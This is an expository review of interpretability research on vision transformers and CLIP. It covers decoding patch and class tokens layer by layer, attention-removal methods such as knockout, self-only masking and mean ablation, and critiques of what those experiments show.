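# Decoding the tokens of vision transformers layer by layer, and what attention contributes to concepts

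## Vision transformers, the shared image-text space and ways to remove attention

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It keeps one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each patch and updates all the vectors together, layer after layer. At the end it turns a single vector into an output, such as a class label or a representation that software can compare with a caption. The vectors in the middle layers have no labels, so interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of trained networks, want to know whether a given vector represents a wheel, a dog or a street, and at which layer it begins to do so.

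The studies in this report translate a vector from the middle of the network into words or class labels, usually with the components the network already uses to produce its final output. They also interfere with self-attention, the operation that moves information between patches, to see which concepts still form. Each of the eight cases below is a study or a small group of studies that uses one or both of these methods. The cases share a few parts and techniques, which need to be explained before the results make sense.

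### Patches and tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which changes the transformer used in language models as little as possible. Its input is a sequence of image patches instead of words or word pieces. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, a patch size of 16 gives 196 patches and a patch size of 32 gives 49. Model names include the patch size, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" model with 32-pixel patches. Base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, Large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers, and Huge has 32 layers and 1,280.

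The model flattens each patch into a row of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$, which gives a vector of the standard length $D$. This vector doesn't include the patch's position in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to each place in the sequence. The position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and the embeddings also reflected the rows and columns of the grid. The sum of the patch vector and position embedding is the starting value of an image token, also called a patch token. The vector keeps this name at every later layer, even as its values change.

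One more vector joins the sequence. The class token belongs to no patch, and its starting value is a learned constant that is the same for every image. Whatever it holds about a particular image at the end, it must have taken from the image tokens on the way. Its final value serves as the representation of the whole image. With the class token in position 0, the input to the first layer is

$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

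### One block, step by step

Each layer of the network, or block, does two things to this sequence:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$

$$z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector separately. MSA is multi-head self-attention. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers.

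Attention works as follows. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

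$D_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors from all tokens, including token $i$ itself. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel (12 in the Base model). Each head has its own matrices, and a final matrix combines the heads' outputs. Researchers often follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) in writing the combined output as a sum with one term per head, which lets them study each head separately.

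In most language models a token can attend only to earlier tokens, but in a standard vision transformer every token attends to every other. Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, points out that this can make it unclear which way information is flowing. Tokens also start mixing information early. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head spreads its attention and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image. So an image token represents a patch mainly in the sense that it began there, and by the middle of the network it may hold a good deal of information about the rest of the image.

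The MLP applies the same function to each token separately. It can transform the information a token already holds, perhaps turning some combination of colour and texture into something closer to "fur", but it cannot bring in information from another patch. Layer normalisation also acts on each token separately. Attention is therefore the only way information moves between positions, and every experiment that tries to isolate a token depends on this.

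Finally, there are the additions. Neither step replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there before. The running vector goes by the name of the residual stream, and because it only ever accumulates, its final value is a sum. Writing $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what the attention layer and the MLP of block $\ell$ add to the class token, the class token ends as

$$z_L^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell$$

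### CLIP and the space that images share with text

A vision transformer trained to classify images needs one more part, a matrix with one row per class. Multiplying it by the final class token gives a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the matrix has 1,000 rows, which gives a vocabulary of 1,000 labels.

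CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, does away with the fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet with the texts that accompanied them. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each ends in a vector. For a batch of $B$ image-text pairs, training computes a similarity for all $B \times B$ combinations:

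$$s_{ij} = \kappa \cdot \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I_i),\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I_i)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t_j)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, and $\kappa$ is a learned scale. The loss treats each row of this table as a multiple-choice question (which text belongs to this image?) and each column as the reverse question, then averages the two:

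$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss compares whole images with whole texts and has no term for where an object is in the image or which patch shows it.

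The two encoders do not produce directly comparable vectors, so a learned linear map at the end of each carries its output into a common space. For an image encoder of the vision-transformer type,

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P \cdot \text{LN}(z_L^0)$$

where $P$ is the projection matrix. This common space is the shared image-text space. An image of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" should land in similar directions there. Apart from an extra normalisation before the first block and a slightly different initialisation, CLIP's vision transformer is the one described above, so the block equations carry over.

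CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the specific classes. The user writes one text per class, for example by putting each class name into the template "A photo of a {label}.", and runs the texts through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older type of image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

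Classification accuracy depends on how the texts are worded. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the bare word "crane" does not distinguish them. Using the template instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Comparing a single image token with such texts is sensitive to wording in the same way, so a poor score may result from the wording of the label.

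In both kinds of model, a fixed map turns the final class token into scores for words. Radford and colleagues note that the text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, which the text encoder generates on demand.

### The direct readout

Every token has the same vector length at every layer. Nothing in the arithmetic, then, stops a researcher from applying the output map to the wrong vector: an image token in place of the class token, or layer 7 in place of layer 12. That is the direct readout. For token $i$ after layer $\ell$ in CLIP, the score for a text $t$ is

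$$\cos\big(P \cdot \text{LN}(z_\ell^i),\; M_{\text{text}}(t)\big)$$

and in a classifier the class matrix takes the place of $P$ and the texts. Joseph describes the operation as equivalent to deleting all the layers between the chosen one and the output.

The best-known form of layer-by-layer decoding comes from language models. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took the matrix that turns GPT-2's final vector into scores for 50,257 word pieces and applied it to the vectors in the middle of the network. These scores are called logits, so the method is known as the "logit lens". The early layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave guesses with the right part of speech, and then the guesses improved. The predictions often settled close to the final one well before the last of the 48 layers.

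The post gives two reasons why the lens should work. Residual additions make it easy for a layer to leave a vector mostly unchanged, so the meaning of each direction tends to persist from layer to layer. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favors spreading a change over many small steps. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate all its vectors at each layer, which would lose no information but make the lens output meaningless. The post also warns that the vectors probably hold information that scores over words do not reveal.

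Later work on language models supported this warning. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens was unreliable on several model families. On one prompt to GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, worked better. Anthropic's Jacobian lens of 2026 instead identifies the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce a given word later. Both lenses must be prepared separately for each layer of every model, while the direct readout needs no such preparation.

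Decoding image tokens in a vision transformer departs further from the model's normal use than the logit lens does in GPT-2. GPT-2's training applies the output matrix at every position, so the logit lens only moves the matrix to an earlier layer, and at the last layer the lens and the model agree by construction. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) notes that a vision transformer's training projects only the class token of the last block onto the space of classes. Decoding an image token therefore changes the position as well as the layer, and even at the last layer it applies $P$ to a kind of vector that $P$ was not trained on.

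The last block makes this worse. The class token's final weighted average uses the image tokens as they were before that block. A model that reads its answer from the class token therefore discards the last block's changes to the image tokens, and the loss does not constrain those changes. The final image tokens might still be readable, since they pass through the same weights as the class token, but this has to be tested. If a readout fails, the concept may be missing from the token, or it may be present in directions that the output map ignores.

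A separate problem is vocabulary, because language models have word pieces as their natural units and image patches have no equivalent. Joseph gives the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might reasonably decode as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". A classifier with 1,000 labels can return only those labels, even when another word would describe the patch better.

### Four ways to intervene

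A researcher can test whether a token needs other tokens to represent a dog by removing attention and checking whether the token still represents one. There are several ways to remove attention, and they compute different things.

The crudest way to remove attention is to set chosen attention weights to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged. The remaining weights then sum to less than one.

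Attention knockout blocks chosen connections by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The softmax then distributes the full attention weight among the remaining tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced the method under this name in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They describe it as "zeroing-out" attention edges, which could also describe the deletion above, but their equation shows that they set the scores to minus infinity.

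Isolated forwarding takes one token at a chosen layer, runs it through the remaining layers without access to any other token, and reads it at the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, do this by dropping the queries and keys and keeping only the token's own value vector. A mask that lets each token attend only to itself has the same effect. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) explain in *iLens* that a softmax over a single permitted key always returns a weight of one, whatever the weight was before masking.

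Mean ablation replaces the output of a whole component, such as an attention layer or a single head, with its average over a dataset, without changing the weights.

A small example with one attention head and two tokens shows how much these differ. The first token attends to itself with weight 0.1 and to the second with weight 0.9. The first token's value vector is (1, 0), and the second's is (0, 1).

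| What the researcher does | Output for the first token |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary attention) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Deletes the cross-token weight, without rescaling | (0.1, 0) |
| Lets the token attend only to itself | (1, 0) |
| Mean ablation | the dataset average, say (0.5, 0.5) |

With only two tokens, knocking out the first token's connection to the second leaves it attending only to itself, so knockout and isolated forwarding both give attention weights of (1, 0). With three tokens, the two methods can differ. If the first token's weights are 0.1 on itself, 0.6 on the second token and 0.3 on the third, knocking out the 0.6 rescales the remaining weights to 0.25 and 0.75, and the first token still takes most of its update from the third.

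"Removing attention" can therefore refer to several experiments. Deletion and making the token attend only to itself both remove the other token's contribution. Their outputs point in the same direction, but the second is ten times as long. Length matters because the layer adds the output to the token's existing vector. Leaving aside normalisation and the output matrix, a token that enters the layer as (1, 1) leaves as (1.1, 1.9) in the normal run, (1.1, 1) after deletion and (2, 1) after attending only to itself. Deletion makes the update much smaller than usual, while attending only to itself keeps the update about the usual size but makes it entirely from the token's own value vector, which supplied a tenth of it in training.

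Later layers may handle either one badly. Ordinary attention always produces a weighted average, so in this example its output lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is on that line, but (0.1, 0) is not, so no attention weights could have produced it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite this as an advantage of the self-only mask, but add that it does not guarantee normal activations in later layers. If a concept disappears after such an intervention, the token may have depended on its neighbours, or the remaining layers may have received input unlike anything in their training.

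The starting layer matters just as much. If isolated forwarding begins at layer 8, the token keeps everything that attention brought it in layers 1 to 7. If it then decodes to "dog" at the end, this shows that the layer-8 vector was enough, together with the MLPs and the token's own value vectors. Showing that the patch alone was enough would require isolating the token from the first layer. Knockout is also limited, because blocking the connection from token A to token B doesn't stop information from A reaching B through token C.

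### Replacement values, and direct against indirect effects

Mean ablation tests something slightly different from the other three methods. It removes everything specific to the current image from a component's output, including what the token drew from itself, and keeps what the component adds equally for every image. Zero ablation instead replaces the output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

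A component's measured importance can depend heavily on what replaces it in an ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways an ablation does damage. It deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it may also pass a misleading value to later layers, which the paper calls spoofing. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that harms the model least, and they prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average. They then compared methods on a task in which GPT-2-small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused and 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation caused. On that task, then, about nine tenths of the median component's apparent importance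 under zero ablation, and two thirds under mean ablation, was an artefact of the replacement value. The proportions could well differ in a vision transformer.

There is also the matter of where to make the replacement. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the sum that makes up the final class token. Since $P$ is linear, it applies to each term separately (they treat the final normalisation in an appendix):

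$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell} P a_\ell + \sum_{\ell} P m_\ell$$

Each term is the direct effect of one layer, meaning what that layer itself adds to the final representation. A layer also has an indirect effect, because its output changes what later layers compute.

Ablating a layer can mean removing its term from the final sum or removing the layer from the running model, and the two can give different results. Suppose one coordinate of the class token starts at 0, layer A adds 1 to it, and a later layer B adds twice the current value. The final value is 3. Removing only A's term from the final sum leaves 2, because B's term was computed with A's output included. Removing A from the running model gives 0, because B then adds twice 0.

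In a vision transformer, an MLP's update to an image token has a direct effect of exactly zero, because it is not part of the sum for the class token. It can affect the output only if a later attention layer carries it to the class token. A test of direct effects would therefore miss the update even if the model could not recognise dogs without it.

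## Reading classes from the tokens of an image classifier

The direct readout is simplest to try on an image classifier, because its output map already corresponds to a list of labels. In 2023, Vilas and colleagues applied that map to every token at every block of seven vision transformers. They then cut attention and removed patches to find out what determines whether a token yields the right class. Later studies borrowed the method, and some later results change the interpretation of the original ones.

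### The class identifiability score

Multiplying the class matrix, here written $W$, by a token's vector gives one score per class:

$$p = W z_\ell^i$$

(The formula in the paper leaves out the final normalisation, both here and for the model's own prediction.) Vilas and colleagues sort the classes by score and look up the place of the correct one. If $k$ of the $|C|$ classes score higher than the correct class, the token's class identifiability is

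$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

A token that ranks the correct class first scores 1. The measure is lenient about lower ranks. With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the correct class hundredth still scores 0.901, and one that ranks the classes at random would average about 0.5. The class identifiability rate is stricter, since it is the percentage of image tokens that score exactly 1. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give a rate of 0.1%.

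The test images came from ImageNet-S, a selection of ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects, and the study used five images per class. These are the results for the last block:

| Variant | What sets it apart | Identifiability rate | Images with at least one token scoring 1 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
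| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | better labels in pre-training | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| CIFAR100 | fine-tuned on a dataset with 100 classes | 90.35% | not given | not given |
| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | averages the image tokens, has no class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

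All seven rates are far above chance, but they can't be used to rank the models, because the CIFAR100 model chooses among 100 labels instead of 1,000 and the Refinement model contains a module designed to make every token readable.

The GAP model surprisingly has the lowest rate, even though it classifies from the average of its final image tokens and training therefore acts on those tokens directly. This can happen because the average can decode to the correct class even when the individual tokens decode to other classes. Suppose one token scores 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for sofa, and another scores 2 for cat, 0 for dog and 3 for sofa. Neither token ranks cat first, but their average does, with 2 for cat and 1.5 each for dog and sofa.

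Vilas and colleagues also point out that the number of images with at least one token that ranks the correct class first is higher than the number the model classifies correctly. In ViT-B/32, 4.42% of images had no such token, while the model misclassified 18.29%, so at least three quarters of the misclassified images had one. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because one such token among the 49 image tokens of ViT-B/32, or the 196 of ViT-B/16, is enough, and picking it out would require knowing the answer.

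In a model that classifies from the class token, the loss does not constrain the last block's image tokens. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, therefore read the image tokens of such models one block earlier. They found that some classifiers give inverted readouts, though the standard ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL models do not.

The readout also works before the last block. In all seven variants, the mean identifiability score rose with depth, both for image tokens and for the class token in models that had one. Scores varied more among image tokens than among class tokens, so the tokens for some parts of an image evidently come to represent a class in earlier layers than others.

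### Labels patch by patch

Joseph, working with Neel Nanda, visualized the differences between patches in 2024 with a tool called the Emoji Logit Lens. It feeds every image token into the 1,000-way classification head and draws the highest-scoring class as an emoji at the patch's position. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final layer's tokens decoded as "cat" on the cat's patches and "toilet" on the toilet's. Joseph describes this as emergent segmentation, because the model was trained with only one label per image.

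The tool can also show the same image at each depth. In Joseph's example, the vectors entering block 9 already decoded to an animal, but to a dog instead of a cat. The label changed to cat only in the vectors entering block 10. A reader who looked no further than the vectors entering block 9 would have wrongly concluded that the model classified the cat as a dog.

Other pictures show the limits of a fixed vocabulary. The centre of a green apple decoded as a bagel, and some children decoded as "abaya", a loose robe. Joseph suspects the "abaya" label was related to the children's ethnicity.

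These maps suggest that each patch keeps its own label, but the pattern is weaker in the larger sample. Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines to separate tokens on the object from those on the surroundings, called context tokens. Object tokens yielded the correct class earlier and more often. But in the last block of ViT-B/32, the object's class also ranked first 56.24% of the time for context tokens, against 71.91% for object tokens. The cat photograph may show the pattern unusually clearly because the toilet has its own ImageNet label, whereas a patch of lawn behind a dog often has no good label to compete with "dog".

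### Cutting attention among the image tokens

To test how much image tokens depend on each other, Vilas and colleagues set all attention weights between different image tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. They conclude that image tokens cannot develop class representations in isolation.

The strength of this conclusion depends partly on whether Vilas and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They describe the operation only as setting weights to zero and don't mention rescaling in the paper or its appendix. The README of their code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, calls this cut "self_only" and doesn't mention rescaling either.

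The difference could be large. Suppose a token spreads its attention evenly over 49 image tokens and the class token, with a weight of 0.02 on each. Without rescaling, the deletion leaves 0.02 on the token itself and 0.02 on the class token, so the attention layer adds almost nothing. With rescaling, both weights become 0.5, and the layer adds a full-sized update from two tokens that normally receive only 4% of the attention. Either way, the next block receives unusual input, and the distortion can grow from block to block. The name "self_only" adds uncertainty because, taken literally, it would mean that the token no longer attends to the class token either.

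The drop to 0.12% may therefore come from missing information, abnormal input to the later blocks, or both. Fine-tuning the model with the cut in place, so that its blocks could adapt to the new input, and then decoding the image tokens again could separate these causes. Vilas and colleagues did not retrain the model after the cut.

If the rate stayed near chance even then, a single patch would probably contain too little information to identify the class. If the rate recovered, the result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might also teach the model a new way of classifying. The model's overall accuracy could not replace the token readout in this test, because the class token could still combine information from all the patches, and accuracy might recover without any single image token decoding to the class.

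Removing only some of the attention connections would disturb the model less than removing all of them. *Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* reports that classification performance fell by only 7% at 75% attention sparsity, and that keeping only local connections preserved performance 7.6 times better than keeping only random ones. These results suggest that classification does not need most attention connections and that neighbouring patches matter most, but they measure the model's output, not the labels of its image tokens. Vilas and colleagues report only the complete cut. Repeating the token readout at several levels of sparsity would show whether the rate declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

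### Cutting attention to the class token

In a second experiment, Vilas and colleagues removed the attention weights between the image tokens and the class token, and the identifiability rate of the image tokens did not change. They infer that image tokens can build a class representation without information from the class token. They also cite earlier work in which vision transformers trained without a class token performed about as well as those with one.

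This result also serves as a control for the first experiment. Interfering with attention cannot by itself explain the damage there, since this cut also interfered with attention and did no harm. The control is mild, though, because the class token is only one of fifty sources in ViT-B/32, and removing it leaves an image token with nearly all of its usual input.

Tokens can also change while the rate stays the same. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) examines "rogue" tokens, which are image tokens whose vectors grow unusually long. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an openly trained version of CLIP, rogue tokens attended to the class token more than other image tokens did, starting around layer 8. Their length then rose sharply around layer 10. Restricting the attention from image tokens to the class token reduced the rogue tokens' length from 108.80 to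 89.22 (18.0%), while ordinary tokens on the object and in the background shrank by only 2.8% and 3.9%. The same restriction also shortened rogue tokens in DINOv2, a model trained without labels.

The class token therefore does affect some image tokens in these models. But neither model is the ViT-B/32 classifier, and a token's length can change without changing its top label. The safest reading of the 2023 result is that, in that one classifier, the top label of the image tokens does not depend on the class token.

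### Removing the object or its surroundings

Vilas and colleagues ran a gentler test that left attention intact. They removed either all the object tokens or all the context tokens at the input, then decoded the remaining tokens at the last block of ViT-B/32.

| Tokens read | Rate with the whole image | Rate after removing the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Context tokens | 56.24% | 38.68% |

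Object tokens lost 27 percentage points when their surroundings were removed, and context tokens lost 18 when the object was removed. The difference may arise partly because the two removals were not the same size. If the surroundings take up more of the picture, removing them leaves fewer tokens to attend to, and that alone could increase the loss. Vilas and colleagues report no comparison in which they removed the same number of patches at random.

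With the object's tokens removed, 38.68% of the context tokens still ranked its class first. Vilas and colleagues infer that the class prototypes include typical surroundings, so a token on a racecourse might yield a horse-related class without a horse in the picture. This is plausible, but the object could also have left a trace in two other ways. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels on the object's edge may contain part of the object but count as context. Also, the object's tokens were removed after the model had added the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their positions and the gap between them had the outline of the missing object.

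The rest of the 56.24% probably reached the context tokens by attention. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) supports this with a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. The study scored every patch and found that most of the highest-scoring patches were background. Masking more than half of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Masking low-scoring patches instead reduced accuracy sharply. So the background pixels were of little use for classification, but the features in those regions correlated strongly with the class token. The paper's explanation is that the model learns during training to spread information about the object into background tokens.

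A class label decoded from a patch is therefore poor evidence that the patch shows the class. The patch may show the object or its typical surroundings, or its token may have received the class from elsewhere in the image. The removal experiment can measure the last two effects on average, but we cannot tell from a single token's readout which explanation applies.

### What attention adds and what the MLPs add

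If attention carries class information between patches, one might expect attention layers to write the class into the tokens. Vilas and colleagues checked this by applying the class matrix to each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. They counted the tokens whose score for the correct class was higher in the layer's output than in its input.

In every variant, attention layers raised the score more often than chance during at least some stages. In the early and middle blocks they did so more for object tokens than for context tokens, which fits the finding that object tokens become readable first. MLPs raised the score less often than chance in most blocks, but did so most often shortly before the end, usually in the second-to-last block.

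The architecture explains the position of that peak. A model with a class token discards the final block's changes to the image tokens, so the second-to-last block's MLP is the last one whose changes to them can affect the output. The GAP model averages the image tokens after the final MLP, and its MLPs influenced the tokens' top labels most in the final block.

Classes can also be read from the weights of the layers. The output matrix of an MLP can be read as a list of vectors, each of which the layer adds to a token in proportion to how well the token matches some learned pattern. Vilas and colleagues compared these vectors with the class prototypes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one vector was closest to racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, and another to rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard and holster. The classes were not always so clearly related. One vector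 in ViT-B/16 was closest to guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran.

Vectors matched prototypes most closely in the MLPs, so a single MLP vector can push a token strongly towards a class. The corresponding vectors in attention layers matched less closely, but in the early blocks they promoted the correct class in more tokens. Attention outputs were also more often composites, meaning that none of the five most active vectors favoured the output's top class. This was true of more than 70% of outputs in the last attention layers of most variants. In the MLPs near the end, 50% to 70% of outputs had the same top class as one of those five vectors.

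Attention therefore makes weaker updates, earlier and across more tokens, while MLPs make strong updates late. In every variant except GAP, active MLP vectors in the penultimate blocks agreed more with the correct class when the image was classified correctly. This is a correlation, and the study did not disable these vectors to see whether accuracy fell.

Attention could matter as much as the MLPs even though its updates look weaker, because the class matrix detects only what already resembles a class. If an attention layer copies "striped" from one patch to another, and an MLP two blocks later turns "striped" and "four-legged" into "zebra", then "zebra" counts as the MLP's contribution in this analysis. The analysis locates the layers where class labels become readable, but the information used to form them may have arrived much earlier.

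### Why accurate probes picked the wrong tokens

Researchers can also read a token with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, using labelled examples, to test whether they contain some piece of information. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class. In some of the inner layers, the probes recovered the correct class more accurately than the class matrix did.

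They then tested whether the tokens that probes read well were the ones the model relied on. They ranked the tokens by how clearly the probe recovered the class, then removed them one at a time and measured accuracy. If the ranking reflects the model's reliance on each token, accuracy should fall little when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first and quickly when the highest-ranked are removed first. The probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered.

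Removing the tokens from which a probe best reads the class may not change the model's output. Suppose each token has two numbers. The class matrix and all later layers use only the first, but the second happens to differ between cats and dogs. A probe will learn to use the second number and may classify perfectly, but removing the tokens where that number best separates the classes has no effect on the output because the model doesn't use it. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Removing a token may also have little effect because the information is redundant. If thirty tokens all contain the class, the model can do without any one of them.

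The comparison was not quite even, however, because the rival ranking came from a gradient method rather than from the class identifiability of each token. This method projects the class token onto the correct class at each block and calculates how much the match would improve if the class token attended more to a given image token. With this ranking, ViT-B/32 kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of its tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked.

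Averaged over the removal process, accuracy was 83.63% when the least important tokens were removed first and 41.28% when the most important were removed first. An established attribution method did slightly better in both cases, with 84.54% and 39.29%. But the gradient method directly measures what would help the class token, and the probes did not have that information. The experiment is good evidence against using probe accuracy to measure a token's importance, but it did not test whether the token's direct readout is a better measure.

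The direct readout has the opposite weakness to the probe's, since it can miss information that a later layer is about to use.

### Following the class token through the layers

Some later studies avoid the problem of image tokens by reading only the class token. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) did this for a ViT-L/16 on 5,000 images. The class ranked first in the final output tended to settle at an earlier layer than the class ranked second, the second before the third, and so on. The agreement with a strict order was moderate but statistically significant. The class token may therefore keep changing after the top class is fixed, in ways that affect only the lower-ranked classes.

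*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) has made such studies easier to run. The toolkit gives uniform access to the internal vectors of more than 75 vision and video transformers, with the logit lens and ablations built in. It also includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of features from a large learned dictionary. In CLIP, the share of dictionary features in use grew with depth for the class token and shrank for the image tokens. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as information moving from the patches into the global representation, which a readout restricted to class labels could not have detected.

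Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, used class-token readouts to study what changes when a model learns to cope with damaged images. "Adversarial" is a loose term here, since the damage was ordinary blur or noise rather than an attack designed to fool the model. They fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images each, using one of three levels of blur or one of three levels of noise for each copy. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Training on blur did not help with noise, nor did training on noise help with blur.

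At each layer, Gao and colleagues applied the classification head to the class token and recorded the probability of the correct class. This probability was about the same in all the models in the early layers, but in the middle to late layers it was higher in those trained on the strongest damage. After fine-tuning, the correct class also ranked first at an earlier layer, and this shift was clearer for blur than for noise.

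The average for that first layer covers only images for which the model ranked the correct class first at some layer. The fine-tuned models got more images right, so their averages may include images that the original model never recognised. These images are probably harder and would push the average later, so this selection is unlikely to have produced the result.

A more serious doubt is that, if fine-tuning changed the blocks and the classification head together, the class token may hold no more information at the middle layers than before, and may simply match the head at an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues found that the sparse features of clean and blurred images were about as similar after fine-tuning as before it, though they examined only the second-to-last block. Fitting a separate lens to each layer of both models would help show whether the fine-tuned model recognizes the class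 earlier or the head can just read it earlier.

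## Patch readouts that point away from the object

In the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues examined, tokens on the object yielded the right class more often than tokens on the background. In October 2026, Schaffer and colleagues tested how general this pattern is by decoding the image tokens of dozens of trained vision transformers. Most classifiers showed it, but in a few accurate classifiers and every contrastive model in the comparison, background tokens scored higher for the object's label than the object's own tokens did.

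### The alignment share

The measurement needs images with a known object outline. A token counts as an object token if more than half of its patch's pixels lie inside the outline, and as a background token otherwise. The direct readout gives each token $i$ a score $S_i$ for the object's true class, which is a logit in a classifier and a cosine similarity with a text such as "a photo of a dog" in a CLIP-type model. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of object tokens and $\mathcal{M}^c$ the set of background tokens, the object score and the background score are the two averages

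$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} S_i, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}^c|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}^c} S_i$$

The share $A$ is the percentage of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is larger than $S_{\text{bg}}$. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. If the scores were unrelated to the object, $A$ would be around 50%, so a share of 2% is as far from chance as 98%.

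$A$ compares tokens for one class, whereas class identifiability compares classes within one token, so the two can give different results. Suppose an object token scores 5 for dog and 1 for cat, and a background token scores 6 for dog and 0 for cat. Both tokens rank dog first, but the dog map is inverted because the background token has the higher dog score.

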